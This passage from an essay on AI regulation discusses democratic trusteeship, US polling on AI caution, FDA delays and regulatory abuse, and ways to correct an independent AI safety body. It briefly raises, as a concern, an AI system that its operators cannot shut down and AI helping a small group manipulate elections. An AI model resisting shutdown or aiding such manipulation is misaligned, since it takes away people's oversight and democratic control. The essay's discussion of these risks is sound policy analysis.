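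A trustee of this kind does not have to guess what future people will want. Thompson thinks we can be fairly sure that they will not want foul air or chronic disease, but much less sure about their other wishes. Major policies also affect who is born, by changing who meets and when they have children. Someone born because of a policy can hardly complain that it made them worse off, unless their life is worse than never existing. Protecting the democratic process avoids this problem because the value of doing so does not depend on who the future citizens will be.

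Suppose a trustee bans AI companions, which talk to lonely people, after predicting that future people will regret having fewer human friends. Another trustee might as easily predict that they will be grateful for the company. Thompson's trustee would instead ask whether the next generation could still change the policy, and would normally leave the matter to ordinary politics. Thompson's trustee would worry much more about an AI system that its operators could not shut down, or one that helped a small group manipulate elections.

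Reversibility also explains why this trustee might resist voters over a release. If a developer lets anyone download a dangerous model, a later parliament can't recall every copy, but it could lift a ban on the release. A ban can also do harm, since people may die waiting for a treatment, but it usually leaves later voters with more choices.

Thompson's principle also limits insulation. He allows present voters to restrict later ones only when this is necessary for later majorities to make settled, informed decisions. A safety body that future voters could not abolish would take away some of the control it was supposed to protect. Thompson would let trustees suspend a government action temporarily, but an independent court would have to review their challenge. Governments would also have to justify decisions that weakened future citizens' ability to govern themselves.

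Democratic trusteeship covers only part of an AI body's work. A fraud that used AI to empty thousands of bank accounts would do serious harm without damaging democracy, so the body would also need an ordinary mandate to protect living people. *Who should represent future generations in climate planning?* (2022) suggests instead choosing representatives whom future people could hypothetically accept, but someone still has to judge what those people would accept.

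### Who wants more caution?

American polls mostly suggest that voters want to take fewer risks than the safety body does, contrary to the assumption made so far. In spring 2025 Gallup asked more than 3,000 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose keeping the rules and 9 percent chose faster development.

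A May 2026 survey of 1,002 registered voters found almost the same division. 80 percent said AI regulation should put protecting the public interest first, and 19 percent chose promoting innovation, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). In October, Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), written for the research centre AP-NORC, reports from the same poll that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

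CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults in September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely. More wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. Yet most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which would be difficult while slowing down.

These questions make caution easy to choose. Hardly anyone opposes "protecting the public interest", and none asked how many months people would wait for a better cancer test. Voters also said they wanted disaster prevention but rewarded presidents mainly for relief (Healy and Malhotra; Gilens and colleagues), so people who favor caution in a poll may not vote for it. The polls show that most Americans lean toward caution, but not how much risk they would accept.

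The polls also do not show that younger people, who will live longest with the results, want more caution than older people. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. But in the May survey, 69 percent of voters under 30 thought regulation was urgent, compared with 84 percent of those aged 65 and over.

If voters want more caution than officials do, insulating a body from officials and insulating it from voters have opposite effects. In the earlier example, releasing an unsafe model brought benefits of 50 and harm of 30. Suppose officials count harm once and would release the model, while voters count harm double and want to block it, because 50 − 60 = −10. A delegate who counts harm double and can resist officials will block the release, as voters want. Without that protection, officials will release the model.

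Some devices insulate the body from officials, some from voters, and some from both. A duty to publish test results weakens officials' control and gives voters more information, so it is easy to defend democratically. Secret meetings weaken voters' control, because voters cannot see what the body does while officials can still influence it privately. A long term makes the director harder for both groups to remove.

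Voters may not trust a safety body to use this freedom well. In a January 2026 survey of 1,005 registered voters, Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) found that 63 percent lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. The president's strongest supporters were among the few groups in which most people were confident. Some of this trust probably depends on who is in power, and a body that outlasts one president might eventually earn wider trust.

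### When the body is wrong or unfair

A safety body will sometimes be too cautious, as critics say of America's nuclear regulator. American drug regulation is a better-studied example. By the early 1970s, critics complained that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved useful drugs years after European regulators. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees so that it could hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. Approval times fell by roughly half.

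Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs brought economic gains worth between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the losses from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 years. These figures depend on how one converts money into years of life, and some of the earlier delay came from understaffing rather than caution. Still, it took about twenty years to correct a problem that was probably causing many deaths.

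The FDA's standard of proof can also be too strict for one disease and too lenient for another. It normally accepts about a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that does not work. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated in 2019 that the best figure would be about 24 to 28 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and below 2 percent for prostate cancer. An AI body that applied one threshold to a medical model and a video generator could likewise be too strict with one and too lenient with the other.

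Abuse is harder to detect than honest error, because an unfair official can usually give a plausible safety reason. In 2018 the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, sued New York's former financial regulator, Maria Vullo, alleging that she had pressed insurers to cut ties with it because she disliked its politics. In 2024 the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the NRA had described a plausible violation of free speech, but it did not decide whether the allegations were true.

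Vullo was a governor's appointee, so this was not a failure of insulation. But a protected director of an AI body could misuse safety powers in the same way, for instance by ordering repeated tests of one developer's models while its rivals released theirs. The protections that stop a president from punishing a company would also make this director harder to stop, because ministers could not simply dismiss the director.

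### Correction without day-to-day control

A country can correct an independent body without letting ministers direct it. An open override can deal with an emergency, but most mistakes need other methods.

| Method | Catches best | Tends to miss | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reasons | Ignored evidence, inconsistent decisions | Errors in secret evidence | Days or weeks |
| Judicial review | Unlawful or unfair treatment | Lawful but mistaken estimates of risk | Days for a temporary order, months or years for a ruling |
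| Outside audit | Repeated errors in one direction | A single urgent mistake | Several months |
| Legislative renewal | A bad mandate or level of risk | Errors about one model | Years |
| Citizens' assembly | Trade-offs that informed people reject | Technical errors | About a year |

Public reasons work fastest because anyone can check them. If the body blocks a model for helping novices with cyberattacks but approved a similar one the month before, the developer will point this out, but nobody has the same incentive to complain about leniency. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows a partial remedy from banking, where regulators use a standard indicator of credit growth to guide decisions about how much capital banks must hold. An AI regulator would publish an indicator of how fast capabilities were advancing. The regulator would keep the final decision, but it would have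 to explain why if the indicator rose sharply and it did not tighten its requirements.

Courts are better at correcting unfairness than bad science, because judges usually hesitate to replace experts' estimates with their own. A judge can suspend an order within days, but a full ruling takes longer. One court struck down a designation of Anthropic as a security risk about five months after the Pentagon formally blacklisted the company. The ban on Fable 5 ended before a court would normally have finished such a case.

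Judicial review also catches too much caution more often than too little. A developer has millions of dollars at stake and can sue over a refusal, but a member of the public usually cannot show that a risky approval has harmed them personally. The law could let independent researchers or hospital groups challenge approvals too. Lawyers with security clearance could examine secret evidence in a closed hearing.

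An outside audit can find patterns that are hard to see in single cases. After British inflation passed 11 percent in 2022, the Bank of England appointed Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. About nine months later, he reported that some of the Bank's important software was out of date. His review could improve later interest rate decisions, though it could not undo earlier ones.

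An AI body's auditors would have trouble judging refusals, because nobody sees what a blocked model would have done. They could look for evidence in countries that allowed the same model. To check for bias, they could have other experts reassess old cases without knowing which company was involved. Suppose one developer submits a quarter of all models but receives all four of a year's refusals. If refusals were random, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. The developer's models might be more dangerous, but the auditors should check whether that explains the refusals.

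Legislative renewal is slower and can change the body's purpose. Congress has to renew the FDA's fee law every five years. The painkiller Vioxx left the market in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks, and Congress used the next renewal, in 2007, to give the agency stronger powers over drugs already on sale. Regular renewal can therefore correct a regulator that is too lenient as well as one that is too slow, though three years would be a long time to wait for such a correction in AI.

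A citizens' assembly brings randomly chosen people together to study a question and recommend an answer. Thompson describes one in British Columbia that spent nine months studying the province's voting system, and reports that nearly all its members became remarkably competent. In a 2005 referendum, 58 percent of voters supported the assembly's proposal, just short of the 60 percent it needed.

Lafont would not let such an assembly make binding decisions. People who did not take part have no particular reason to think that its majority shares their values, so obeying it would be another kind of blind deference. The assembly could instead advise parliament on how long people would wait for a useful medical model if the delay prevented a given chance of an attack. Pollsters have not asked that question, and parliament would still have to vote on the answer.
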